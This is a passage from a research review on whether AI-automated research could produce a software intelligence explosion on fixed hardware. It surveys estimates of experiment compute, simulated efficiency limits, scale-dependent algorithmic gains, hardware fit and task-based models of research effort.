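More direct evidence comes from the size of the experiments that led to successful ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in pre-training, the main stage of training a language model. (This is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Erdil's co-author Matthew Barnett.) He chose innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024, or in their predecessors.

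For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the speed of the hardware. The experiments for the transformer, the design nearly all language models use, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and all of the models were trained on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible compute. Most of these were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Researchers can check them without training a whole model, though testing them at scale may require thousands of chips for a short time.

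Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under strict limits on compute. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the total compute needed rose 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware rose 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue to 2028, the typical innovation will need 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s, still 10 to 100 times less than developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

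The more recent innovations fit the limits much less well. None of the eight from 2024 falls below GPT-2's training compute of roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP, and seven exceed it more than thirtyfold. The catalogue has no hardware figures for the 2024 innovations, so the result for eight H100s depends entirely on innovations from before 2024.

Even so, the totals are small compared with a modern hardware base. All the experiments in the catalogue together used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, between 1.5% and 15% of the compute for one 2025 frontier model. But this counts only published experiments on ideas that worked. If a hundred ideas failed for each one that succeeded, and each used similar compute, the total would be comparable to one or more frontier training runs. Barnett also leaves out later tests that confirmed an innovation at larger scale, the earlier research it built on, and unpublished work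 at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The growth rates allow a rough estimate of s. If frontier runs grew fourfold a year while efficiency tripled, their effective compute grew twelvefold, and effective compute for the experiments in Barnett's catalogue grew about 7.6-fold. If the same relationship held on fixed hardware, a tenfold gain in efficiency would allow only about 1.5 times as many useful experiments, which puts s at about 0.18. With complementary inputs, an explosion would require an r above about 5. Across Barnett's interval for the growth rate, that threshold ranges from about 3 to 15.

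This probably overstates the difficulty, because the catalogue records how much compute researchers used, not how much they needed. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware ran larger experiments, and he expects researchers short of compute to work at smaller scales and stop unpromising runs earlier. They might also look for innovations that need less compute to develop. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already make some extrapolations from very small runs, and that further research could plausibly improve these extrapolations.

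The catalogue also gives every innovation the same weight. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and multi-query attention, a change to how models process text, with no gain in training. If the few innovations that matter most also need the largest experiments, developing half of the catalogue on eight chips would yield much less than half of the progress. Barnett proposes measuring how much compute each innovation saved, which would show how much efficiency researchers gained for the compute they used on experiments.

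## August 2025: how far efficiency could rise on fixed hardware

The growth equation sets no limit on software efficiency. Ord points out that its diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it, so a model in which progress stops needs a separate limit. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) added one to a simulation of the period after full automation, to estimate how much progress an explosion would bring before progress stopped.

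### The simulation

The simulation starts when a developer gets the AI workforce that Forethought described to its interviewees, with 30 copies of each researcher thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the hardware is fixed, and the developer never pauses to let people check the work. Software improves in a series of doublings, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. The time each one takes follows from the last:

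next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to labour alone, so the threshold for acceleration is still 1. The exponent p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. Davidson and Houlden multiply a crowding exponent of 0.6 by a labour share of 0.5 to get a median p of 0.3, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

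| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the efficiency limit (orders of magnitude) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of more AI researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the rate of software progress just after full automation divided by the rate from 2020 to 2024. Forethought's interviews imply a factor of 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewer put the question. A calculation based on researchers' guesses about working with a tenth of their compute gives 21. The simulation's assumptions give 15, the product of 30^0.5 from thinking 30 times as fast and 30^0.3 from having 30 times as many researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious. Weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by the time full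 automation arrives.

### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, each time drawing values at random from these ranges. The table gives the share of runs in which a given amount of progress took place within a year or within four months.

| Progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 57% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 18% | 12% |

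They round the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%, and advise against taking more than one digit seriously.

A "year of progress" means a year of overall AI progress at the recent pace, and Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to growing compute. With hardware fixed, all progress has to come from software, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as it has recently, and making ten years of progress requires 20 times. Effective compute for AI development has grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress amounts to about a thousandfold increase. The step from GPT-2 to ChatGPT took about three years, as did the step from ChatGPT to OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

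The three-year result depends more on the initial speed-up than on any later acceleration. Davidson and Houlden spread the speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32, which gives it a 60% chance of exceeding 6. A developer that kept its initial pace for a year would therefore reach three years of progress about as often as the simulated developer does. The speed-up has a 17% chance of exceeding 20, which is also close to the simulated figure for ten years. The figures match partly by luck, because some simulated explosions speed up while others slow down or approach the limit.

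Acceleration matters more over four months, because ten years of progress in that time requires a 60-fold speed-up. No initial speed-up in the range is that high, so the whole 12% comes from runs in which progress accelerates.

Including the time needed to retrain models barely changes these results. One variant starts before full automation and lets AI speed up research gradually, while compute grows 4,096-fold over five years. Davidson and Houlden raised the median r to 1.7 for this variant and put the limit 9 to 19 orders of magnitude away, since the simulation begins with less advanced software. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, but part of that progress happens while hardware is still growing.

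### How the limit flattens the curve

Davidson and Houlden bring r down to zero at the efficiency limit by subtracting the same amount at every doubling. If N doublings separate full automation from the limit and r starts at r₀, then after n doublings

r = r₀ (1 − n/N)

Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1, which happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings, where r₀ is the starting value of r. For the median r₀ of 1.2, that fraction is one sixth. Acceleration then ends after about 3 of 20 doublings if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after about 9 of 53 if it is 16 orders of magnitude away.

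The next table applies the simulation's formula to several starting values of r, with p = 0.3 and 3.3 doublings per order of magnitude. Pace is expressed as a multiple of the pace just after full automation.

| r at the start | Doublings before progress slows, limit at 6 orders | Same, limit at 16 orders | Fastest pace, limit at 6 orders | Same, limit at 16 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
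| 1.2 | 3 | 9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 27 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 3.6 | 14 | 38 | 4.9 | about 60 |

With median returns, then, there is hardly any acceleration. The pace jumps when the AI researchers arrive, rises by at most another fifth and then declines. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the pace falls to about 60% of its initial value after half of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and to less than a thousandth after nine-tenths of them. Efficiency keeps rising, but more and more slowly as it approaches the limit.

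A more distant limit raises the level at which progress ends and makes r fall more slowly. This is why the pace in the last row of the table differs so much between the two distances, even though both cases start with the same returns.

Davidson and Houlden disagree with Erdil and Barnett, who expected an explosion to stop before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson and Houlden expect one to last for at least several orders of magnitude. Much of the gap depends on whether an explosion lasts only while progress is accelerating or for as long as progress stays fast. With an r of 1.2, acceleration ends after a tenfold gain under the nearest limit, which is about where Erdil and Barnett put the end, and after a roughly 460-fold gain under the farthest. Fast progress can continue well beyond either point, because the initial speed-up remains when acceleration stops.

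### Does r fall in a straight line?

No measurement supports a steady fall in r. Davidson and Houlden adopted it as a simple way to make r reach zero at the limit, and they warn that it could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse much earlier if large improvements require huge experiments that fixed hardware cannot run, or they might stay near their starting value until efficiency is within a factor of ten of the limit.

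How much progress accelerates depends on how r falls as efficiency approaches the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away. If r falls steadily, the pace peaks about 14% above its initial value. If r stays at 1.2 until the last order of magnitude, progress accelerates through about 33 doublings and the pace triples. If r drops below 1 almost at once, progress barely accelerates, and most of the distance to the limit would take too long to cross to be of much practical use.

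Davidson and Houlden also used the straight line to choose the median r. Their last adjustment cut r by 0.5, from 1.7 to 1.2, to allow for the improvements that developers would make before full automation. For that adjustment, they put the limit about 10 orders of magnitude away, so r fell by 0.17 with each order of magnitude. In the simulation, r starts at 1.2 and the median limit is 11 orders of magnitude beyond full automation, so r falls by only 0.11 with each. At the earlier rate, it would reach zero after 7 orders of magnitude instead of 11.

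### Measuring the distance from human learning

The estimate of how far efficiency could rise uses the human brain as a halfway mark. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, so over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds, a person uses about 10^24 FLOP to become an expert. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first system capable of full automation takes 10^28 FLOP to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by 2030. They also assume that each unit of computation is as useful in the finished system as in an expert's brain. On these assumptions, the system learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, so it would have to improve by 4 orders of magnitude to match human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

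Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) made the same comparison six months earlier in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, using a training run of 10^29 FLOP. They estimated that human learning was 5 orders of magnitude more efficient than that run, and that the limit was 9 to 17 orders of magnitude above it. They thought chips could gain only about 2 orders of magnitude in energy efficiency without a change of technology.

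Human learning is itself far from ideal, and Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on it:

| Source of improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better explanations and demonstrations | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3 to 10 times |
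| Better learning algorithms than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct exchange of information between AI systems | 3 to 10 times |

Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10, because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

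The largest item has an explicit calculation behind it, while the other six are guesses without a comparable one. The Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of language models, found that models make the best use of training compute when they learn from about 20 pieces of text for each of their parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. A brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second. If the same rule applied to brains, a smaller network with far more data could reach the same performance with about 30,000 times less compute. But brains may follow a different rule, and nobody has matched a person by training a network with anything like this ratio of connections to data.

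In the online discussion *how quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a reader singled out this part of the estimate, complaining that a 40-page paper with a growth model and thousands of random draws looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. The criticism is fair for the efficiency limit. Davidson and Houlden call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and the distance to the limit its most uncertain quantity. The criticism applies less to the three-year result, since even their nearest limit leaves room for six years of progress. Ten years of progress requires a limit more than 10 orders of magnitude away, and in 40% of their range the limit is too close for that, however fast progress is.

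Gains on this scale would also be far larger than any on record. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Reaching even the nearest limit in the simulation would require a further millionfold gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more confidently that there is room for improvement. It estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do, and that the limit is likely far above the human level.

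The estimate is of how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute. Davidson and Houlden think there is much less room to reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable system, because no software could train a human-level system with only the computation GPT-4 uses to produce a single word. A developer that used every efficiency gain to train equally capable models with less compute might therefore reach a limit sooner than the simulation suggests.

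### Less room after a smaller training run

How far software could improve depends on the assumed size of the first training run, and therefore on the hardware available. Davidson and Houlden did not work through a smaller run, but the result can be inferred from their method. If full automation arrived with a run of 10^26 FLOP, around the largest carried out in 2025, the system would learn only 100 times less efficiently than a person. The gap to human learning efficiency would shrink from 4 orders of magnitude to 2, and the total distance to the limit from 6–16 to 4–14. With a starting r of 1.2, acceleration would then end after about 2 doublings if the limit were 4 orders of magnitude away, and after about 8 if it were 14.

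This is because a developer with a hundredth of the compute can reach the same ability only if its software is already 100 times better. It has to make those improvements before full automation, while a developer with more hardware can reach full automation with less efficient software and make them afterwards. On this reasoning, abundant hardware makes an explosion larger as well as faster.

The inference assumes that the system is as capable as the one trained with 10^28 FLOP, that human learning still takes 10^24 FLOP, and that the efficiency limit is the same distance above human learning in both cases. The first assumption matters most. If 10^26 FLOP were enough because automating AI research takes less ability than expected, the software would not need to be better than in the original estimate, and the room for improvement need not shrink. The inference also leaves out any change in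 r. By the straight-line rule, a developer that had already used up two orders of magnitude of the room for improvement should start with lower returns, which would end acceleration even sooner.

### Separate limits for separate parts

Some parts of an AI system's software have much more room for improvement than others, which a single estimate of the distance to the limit doesn't show. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If a kernel already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. AI researchers might find that gain quickly, but they could not repeat it. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

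A part with a low limit can also hold back parts that are still improving. Cunningham and colleagues consider two processes that a system needs and whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and A is the efficiency of the whole. Suppose each process uses half of the compute. If AI researchers make the second process ten times as efficient, the whole job still needs 55% of the original compute, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Making it a thousand times as efficient raises the overall gain to almost twofold, and the gain can't exceed twofold unless the first process improves too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress may meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration for a while and then stall.

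If the limits differ this much, r is unlikely to fall smoothly. It could drop each time researchers exhaust one source of gains, and recover when they improve a part that had been limiting the rest. The gains in Davidson and Houlden's list may also require a very different kind of system from the one that starts the explosion. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network may use compute much less efficiently than some other design, that training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills, and that flaws in the first AI system could stop progress early.

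Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take little compute to check, as when researchers try to make a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with new model designs, which take a lot of compute to test. On fixed hardware, a spurt of progress is therefore most likely to stall at the improvements whose experiments need the most compute.

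## November 2025: efficiency gains that depend on the scale of hardware

Some algorithms save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson had tried to allow for this by multiplying his estimate of r by 9/16, a factor he took from two studies of image recognition. No comparable measurement existed for language models, partly because the usual methods assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, makes this assumption when it estimates progress from test scores, and mentions the possibility that savings grow with scale only in an appendix, as a subject for future work.

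Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate was that algorithms for training language models had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where that gain came from, they rebuilt older designs and trained them alongside newer ones. The oldest was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The transformer, which replaced it after 2017, compares all the words in a passage with one another at once.

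### Removing one innovation at a time

The first experiments used a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues replaced one modern component with an older one, retrained the model at several learning rates, and recorded how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could achieve. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a text it has not seen.

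| Newer component | What it replaced | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step of the network | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 times |
| Adam, a rule for adjusting parameters during training | Plain gradient descent | 1.87 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original transformer's encoding | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
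| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 times |

These gains are small, and their combined effect is smaller than the separate gains imply. Reverting four components at once (the rescaling, position encoding, activation function and schedule) raised the compute needed only 1.33-fold, compared with about 3.4-fold if the separate gains multiplied. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T. Reverting a single component exaggerates how much its replacement helped, because the old component does not fit the rest of the modern model.

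### An advantage that grows with compute

The next experiments varied the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. To reach 4.4, a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. (The first version of the study had 6.3 and 26, which later commentators quote.)

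The other changes showed almost no such growth. Adam's advantage over plain gradient descent stayed roughly constant as models grew, and so did the modern transformer's advantage over a "retro" version with the four older components.

The fitted curves show why the LSTM falls further behind. Each model's loss approaches a floor of about 1.9, and the part above the floor shrinks as a power of training compute C:

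transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

For the LSTM to match a transformer, its compute must rise as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's advantage, the ratio of the two, therefore grows as C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.5. Starting from an advantage of 8 at 10^15 FLOP, the same line gives:

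| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need, relative to the transformer |
|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 8 times |
| 10^17 FLOP | 48 times |
| 10^19 FLOP | 290 times |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1,700 times |
| 10^23 FLOP | 10,000 times |

Only the top of the table falls within the range of the experiments. For comparison, the modern transformer's advantage over the retro version grows by only about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, because their exponents are so close (0.093 and 0.089).

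Gundlach and colleagues calculated a second gain that depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers use most of any extra compute for larger models and relatively little for more training text. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that model size and text should grow equally fast. If the Chinchilla rule is right, the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive gives a saving of about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP and about 9 times at 2 × 10^23. The older rule came from runs so small that the mistake made almost no difference to them.

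Gundlach and colleagues explain a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 by combining the gains they measured with those they took from the literature. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700, and all the other innovations together contributed a factor of about 2.6. They attribute 89% of the gain to scale-dependent changes, measured in doublings (11.4 out of 12.8).

### Efficiency gains without new ideas

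Suppose a developer had adopted the transformer in 2017, made no further discoveries, and enlarged its training runs at the usual pace. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its algorithms would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, though they would not improve at all relative to the first transformer. On fixed hardware, this apparent progress stops once the developer has adopted the transformer at the largest scale its chips allow.

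Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates how much of the past gain in algorithmic efficiency depended on growth in compute. Between 2017 and 2025, as training compute grew, efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold. If every training run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of about every 7.

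That is roughly half as many doublings for the same human research effort, which would halve r. The reduction is close to the one Davidson took from image recognition. Using it instead would have lowered his median r from 1.2 to about 1.1, just above the threshold for acceleration. In the calculation based on OpenAI's spending, the return to labour on fixed hardware would fall from 0.32 to about 0.16.

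Even the 13-month doubling time is that short mostly because of the transformer. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, a developer that already had 2025's compute in 2017 would have gained 846-fold in efficiency from switching to the transformer, but only about 25-fold from all the advances of the following eight years. A 25-fold gain over eight years is about one doubling every 20 months. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware might go faster because it would have far more researchers, but the historical rate they would be speeding up is much slower than it seemed.

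A larger hardware base also makes each scale-dependent innovation more valuable. If two developers discover something like the transformer and one has 100 times the compute, its gain is six times as large, so its lead in effective compute grows from 100-fold to 600-fold. Extra chips can therefore affect whether an explosion happens at all, whereas in the simplest growth equation they affect only its speed. Suppose each new idea halves the compute needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and this reduction factor grows with compute as C^0.1. For a run of 10^27 FLOP, the same idea cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.2, which is 1.66 doublings instead of one. If ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, an r of 0.8 on the smaller base becomes 1.3 on the larger one, and progress speeds up instead of slowing down.

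This assumes that the advantage depends on physical compute. It could instead depend on how capable the model is, whether that capability comes from more chips or better software. Efficiency gains would then increase the value of later innovations even without more chips. Comparing LSTMs with transformers can't show which it depends on, because within each design a lower loss always came from more compute.

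### Extrapolating from small models

The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and those with the LSTM stayed below 10^17. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that applying the results at 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude, and the scale-dependence could change over that range. The largest training runs of 2025 used about a thousand times more compute than 10^23 FLOP.

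Small errors in the slopes can greatly change the estimated gain over such a wide range of compute. In a revised version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. When they kept the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, with a central estimate of 3,360-fold. When they changed the slope without fixing the curve to any measured point, the gain ranged from 17-fold to about two million-fold. Most of the gain depended on scale in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular total.

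The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on enlarging LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did no better than their one-layer version, but a better recipe for enlarging LSTMs might still narrow the gap. The other studies they cite give mixed evidence. One found that transformer speech models improved faster with scale than LSTMs, while another found little difference between pure transformers and designs that included an LSTM in translation.

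Nearly all the scale-dependent progress also comes from just two changes, which is little evidence of how often such changes occur. Gundlach and colleagues may have missed another, because they assumed a constant twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each word. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that the advantage of these models over ordinary transformers grows with compute, and predicted that it would exceed sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a well-chosen design. That would make the scale-dependent share of past progress even higher.

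However, the study covers only one part of AI development. Its total implies that efficiency grew 2.23-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all software progress, including better data and training after the main stage, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If tenfold is right, the scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified explain only about 30% of the doublings in software efficiency. Fixed hardware would then slow progress much less than the 155-fold figure suggests, unless the other gains also depend on scale.

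### Progress at a constant scale

One way to find out is to measure progress with compute held constant, as *Pretraining progress is mostly data* does. It takes the leading open model recipe and the leading open text dataset from successive years between 2019 and 2025, and trains combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts are not comparable, so the paper judges the models by their answers to ten fairly easy sets of questions.

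Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the improvements raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, doubling it about every 18 months. This is slower than the threefold annual gain in earlier estimates, but it shows that efficiency can improve for years without larger training runs.

Data gains are less certain to carry over to a large hardware base. The experimenters suspect that careful selection helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model can learn from almost everything, and if developers filter too strictly, it has to train on the same passages many times. Forethought cites a study that found filtering becomes harmful with enough compute. The stock of human writing to select from is also finite. The point that most favors an explosion is Greenblatt's observation that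 automated researchers could find many of the kinds of data improvements made in the past by trying different selections and testing the results. Epoch AI adds that AI capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the likelier explanation.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already asked in May 2025 whether algorithms could keep improving if compute stopped growing. They called an innovation "compute-independent" if it helps about equally at every scale, and "compute-dependent" if it helps little or does harm at first but brings large gains with more compute. From published results they estimated these savings:

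| Innovation | Type | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20 to 50 times |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7 to 11 times |
| Sparse attention (each word looks at only some of the others) | dependent | 4.8 to 7 times |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | none, but up to 12 times faster when writing text |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7 times |
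| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67 times |
| FlashAttention | independent | none, but 2 to 4 times faster |

The large savings are all compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues concluded that restrictions on chips would slow AI progress without stopping it. The same reasoning applies to an intelligence explosion with fixed hardware.

Sanderson and colleagues then tested five of the innovations on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The three compute-independent innovations together saved a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, so they were not really independent of scale over this range. Multi-query and sparse attention made training less efficient in the smaller model, where they scored 0.67 and 0.52, and scored close to 1 in the larger one. This fits the idea that they need scale, though neither produced a gain. The scores for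 the larger model are also inconsistent, because with either innovation it finished with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give a score of at least 1 by their own definition. The study is better evidence for the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent innovations than for the size of any gain.

All these measurements track training efficiency, so they would not count the time that multi-query attention saves when a trained model is running. In its inventor's tests, the technique cut the time needed to produce each word from 46 microseconds to 3.8. A developer with a fixed set of chips could use that speedup to run many more AI researchers.

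The most important gains for recent systems may come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. Forethought thinks these gains probably depend on scale, since training can reward success only if the model sometimes succeeds, but says there is no conclusive evidence. If the method only requires a minimum scale, that would be much less of an obstacle than if its advantage kept growing with scale. Any developer able to automate AI research would presumably have passed the minimum already, and could keep using the method on the same chips.

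Forethought draws no firm conclusion about whether scale-dependence makes a software intelligence explosion more or less likely. Past progress at constant compute was slower than it looked, which is a reason to think an explosion is less likely. But if different ideas become worthwhile at each new scale, progress at small scales is a poor predictor of what researchers would find at larger ones. If an explosion began with training runs of 10^32 FLOP, researchers might be able to find many algorithms that were useless at 10^27. Larger experiments would also make such algorithms easier to recognize. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin, so discovering the transformer would take less skill than it did in 2017.

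This favours a late start on a large hardware base, but only if human researchers have not already used up the ideas that the latest scale made worthwhile. Conditions for an explosion are ideal when hardware has recently grown faster than people could explore those ideas. AI researchers could also look for scale-dependent ideas without large runs by comparing how quickly rival designs improve across several small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues did on eight chips. But extrapolating from small runs can mislead. The mistaken rule of 2020 was based on such extrapolation, and developers followed it to scales where it wasted most of their compute.

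### Algorithms that suit the chips

In their comparisons, Gundlach and colleagues count calculations but don't account for how fast a chip can perform them. An LSTM must finish one word before it starts the next, while a transformer can process a whole passage in parallel. Modern AI chips are best at parallel work, so in practice the transformer's advantage is larger than its saving in FLOP.

Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argued that specialized chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue ideas that do not suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. Companies design chips to run transformers well, so researchers may neglect other kinds of model, such as those that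 write by refining a whole text in stages, even if they would eventually prove better.

FlashAttention is a current example of an algorithm built around a particular kind of chip. In a transformer, comparing the words of a passage requires a large table of numbers, and chips can calculate the table much faster than they can move it in and out of their main memory. FlashAttention works through the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's faster memory. It performs about as many calculations as standard attention, but in Sanderson and colleagues' tests it cut training time from 106 minutes to 83 for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 for the larger. The saving comes from the speed gap between the two kinds of memory, so a chip without that gap would gain little.

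In an intelligence explosion, the type of chip available therefore matters as well as the total compute. Suppose AI researchers discover a design that needs a tenth of the calculations but can use only a twentieth of the chips' speed. It would take twice as long to train as the transformer, so they would have no reason to adopt it until someone built different chips. If the design is slow because it lacks well-written low-level programs, AI researchers have abundant labour to write them, but no amount of programming will help if the cause is the layout of the circuits or the memory. A mix of several kinds of chip would leave more designs open to them than equally powerful hardware built entirely for transformers.

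## August to October 2026: running and retraining AI researchers on fixed hardware

A developer's chips have to carry out experiments, run the AI researchers, and train the models that replace those researchers. In August 2026, Ord worked out what changes when an improvement can't speed up research until the next model is trained. In October, Tadepalli modelled how far AI research could advance on a fixed stock of chips used only to run AI researchers.

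### More AI labour and more tasks for it

The growth equation counts research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Learning to do a task better with the same compute counts as a gain in efficiency.

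The human staff and the stock of chips stay constant, and the tasks are complements. Let L be the human staff, X the labour that the chips supply (measured in human researchers) and h the share of tasks that only people can do. If the developer divides people and chips among the tasks as well as possible, research effort is

R = [(1−h)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + h^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, the value in *GATE*. The formula holds as long as all the human staff are working on tasks that AI cannot do.

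Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks, so h is 0.2. If AI labour is equivalent to 10 times the human staff, research effort is 9.9 times what the staff would achieve alone. If AI labour is equivalent to 100 times the staff, the multiple is 32.5, and at 1,000 times it is 52. Even unlimited AI labour would raise it only to 62. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of tasks.

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the staff | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
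|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 32.5 | 52 | 62 |
| 95% | 11 | 91 | 515 | 2,170 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

Along each row only efficiency improves, and the tasks that only humans can do eventually limit progress. The ceiling is L/h^(1/(1−σ)). When AI does 80% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining fifth and put five times as much effort into each, which alone would give a ceiling of 5. Abundant AI work on the other tasks partly compensates for the limited human work and raises the ceiling to 62. The size of this effect depends on σ, and across Tadepalli's range the ceiling goes from 5 at σ = 0 to about 13,000 at σ = 0.83. Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks, so 62 is only an illustration.

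Capability is the only thing that improves down each column. If the chips can do the work of 10 people for every member of staff, total effort can never exceed 11 times that of the staff, however many tasks AI learns to do. Each newly automated task takes compute away from the other automated tasks. Once AI can do more than 91% of the tasks, each one gets so little compute that the developer does best to move some people back to tasks that AI can also do. Automating more tasks then adds nothing until the AI researchers need less compute to run.

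### What the number of chips changes

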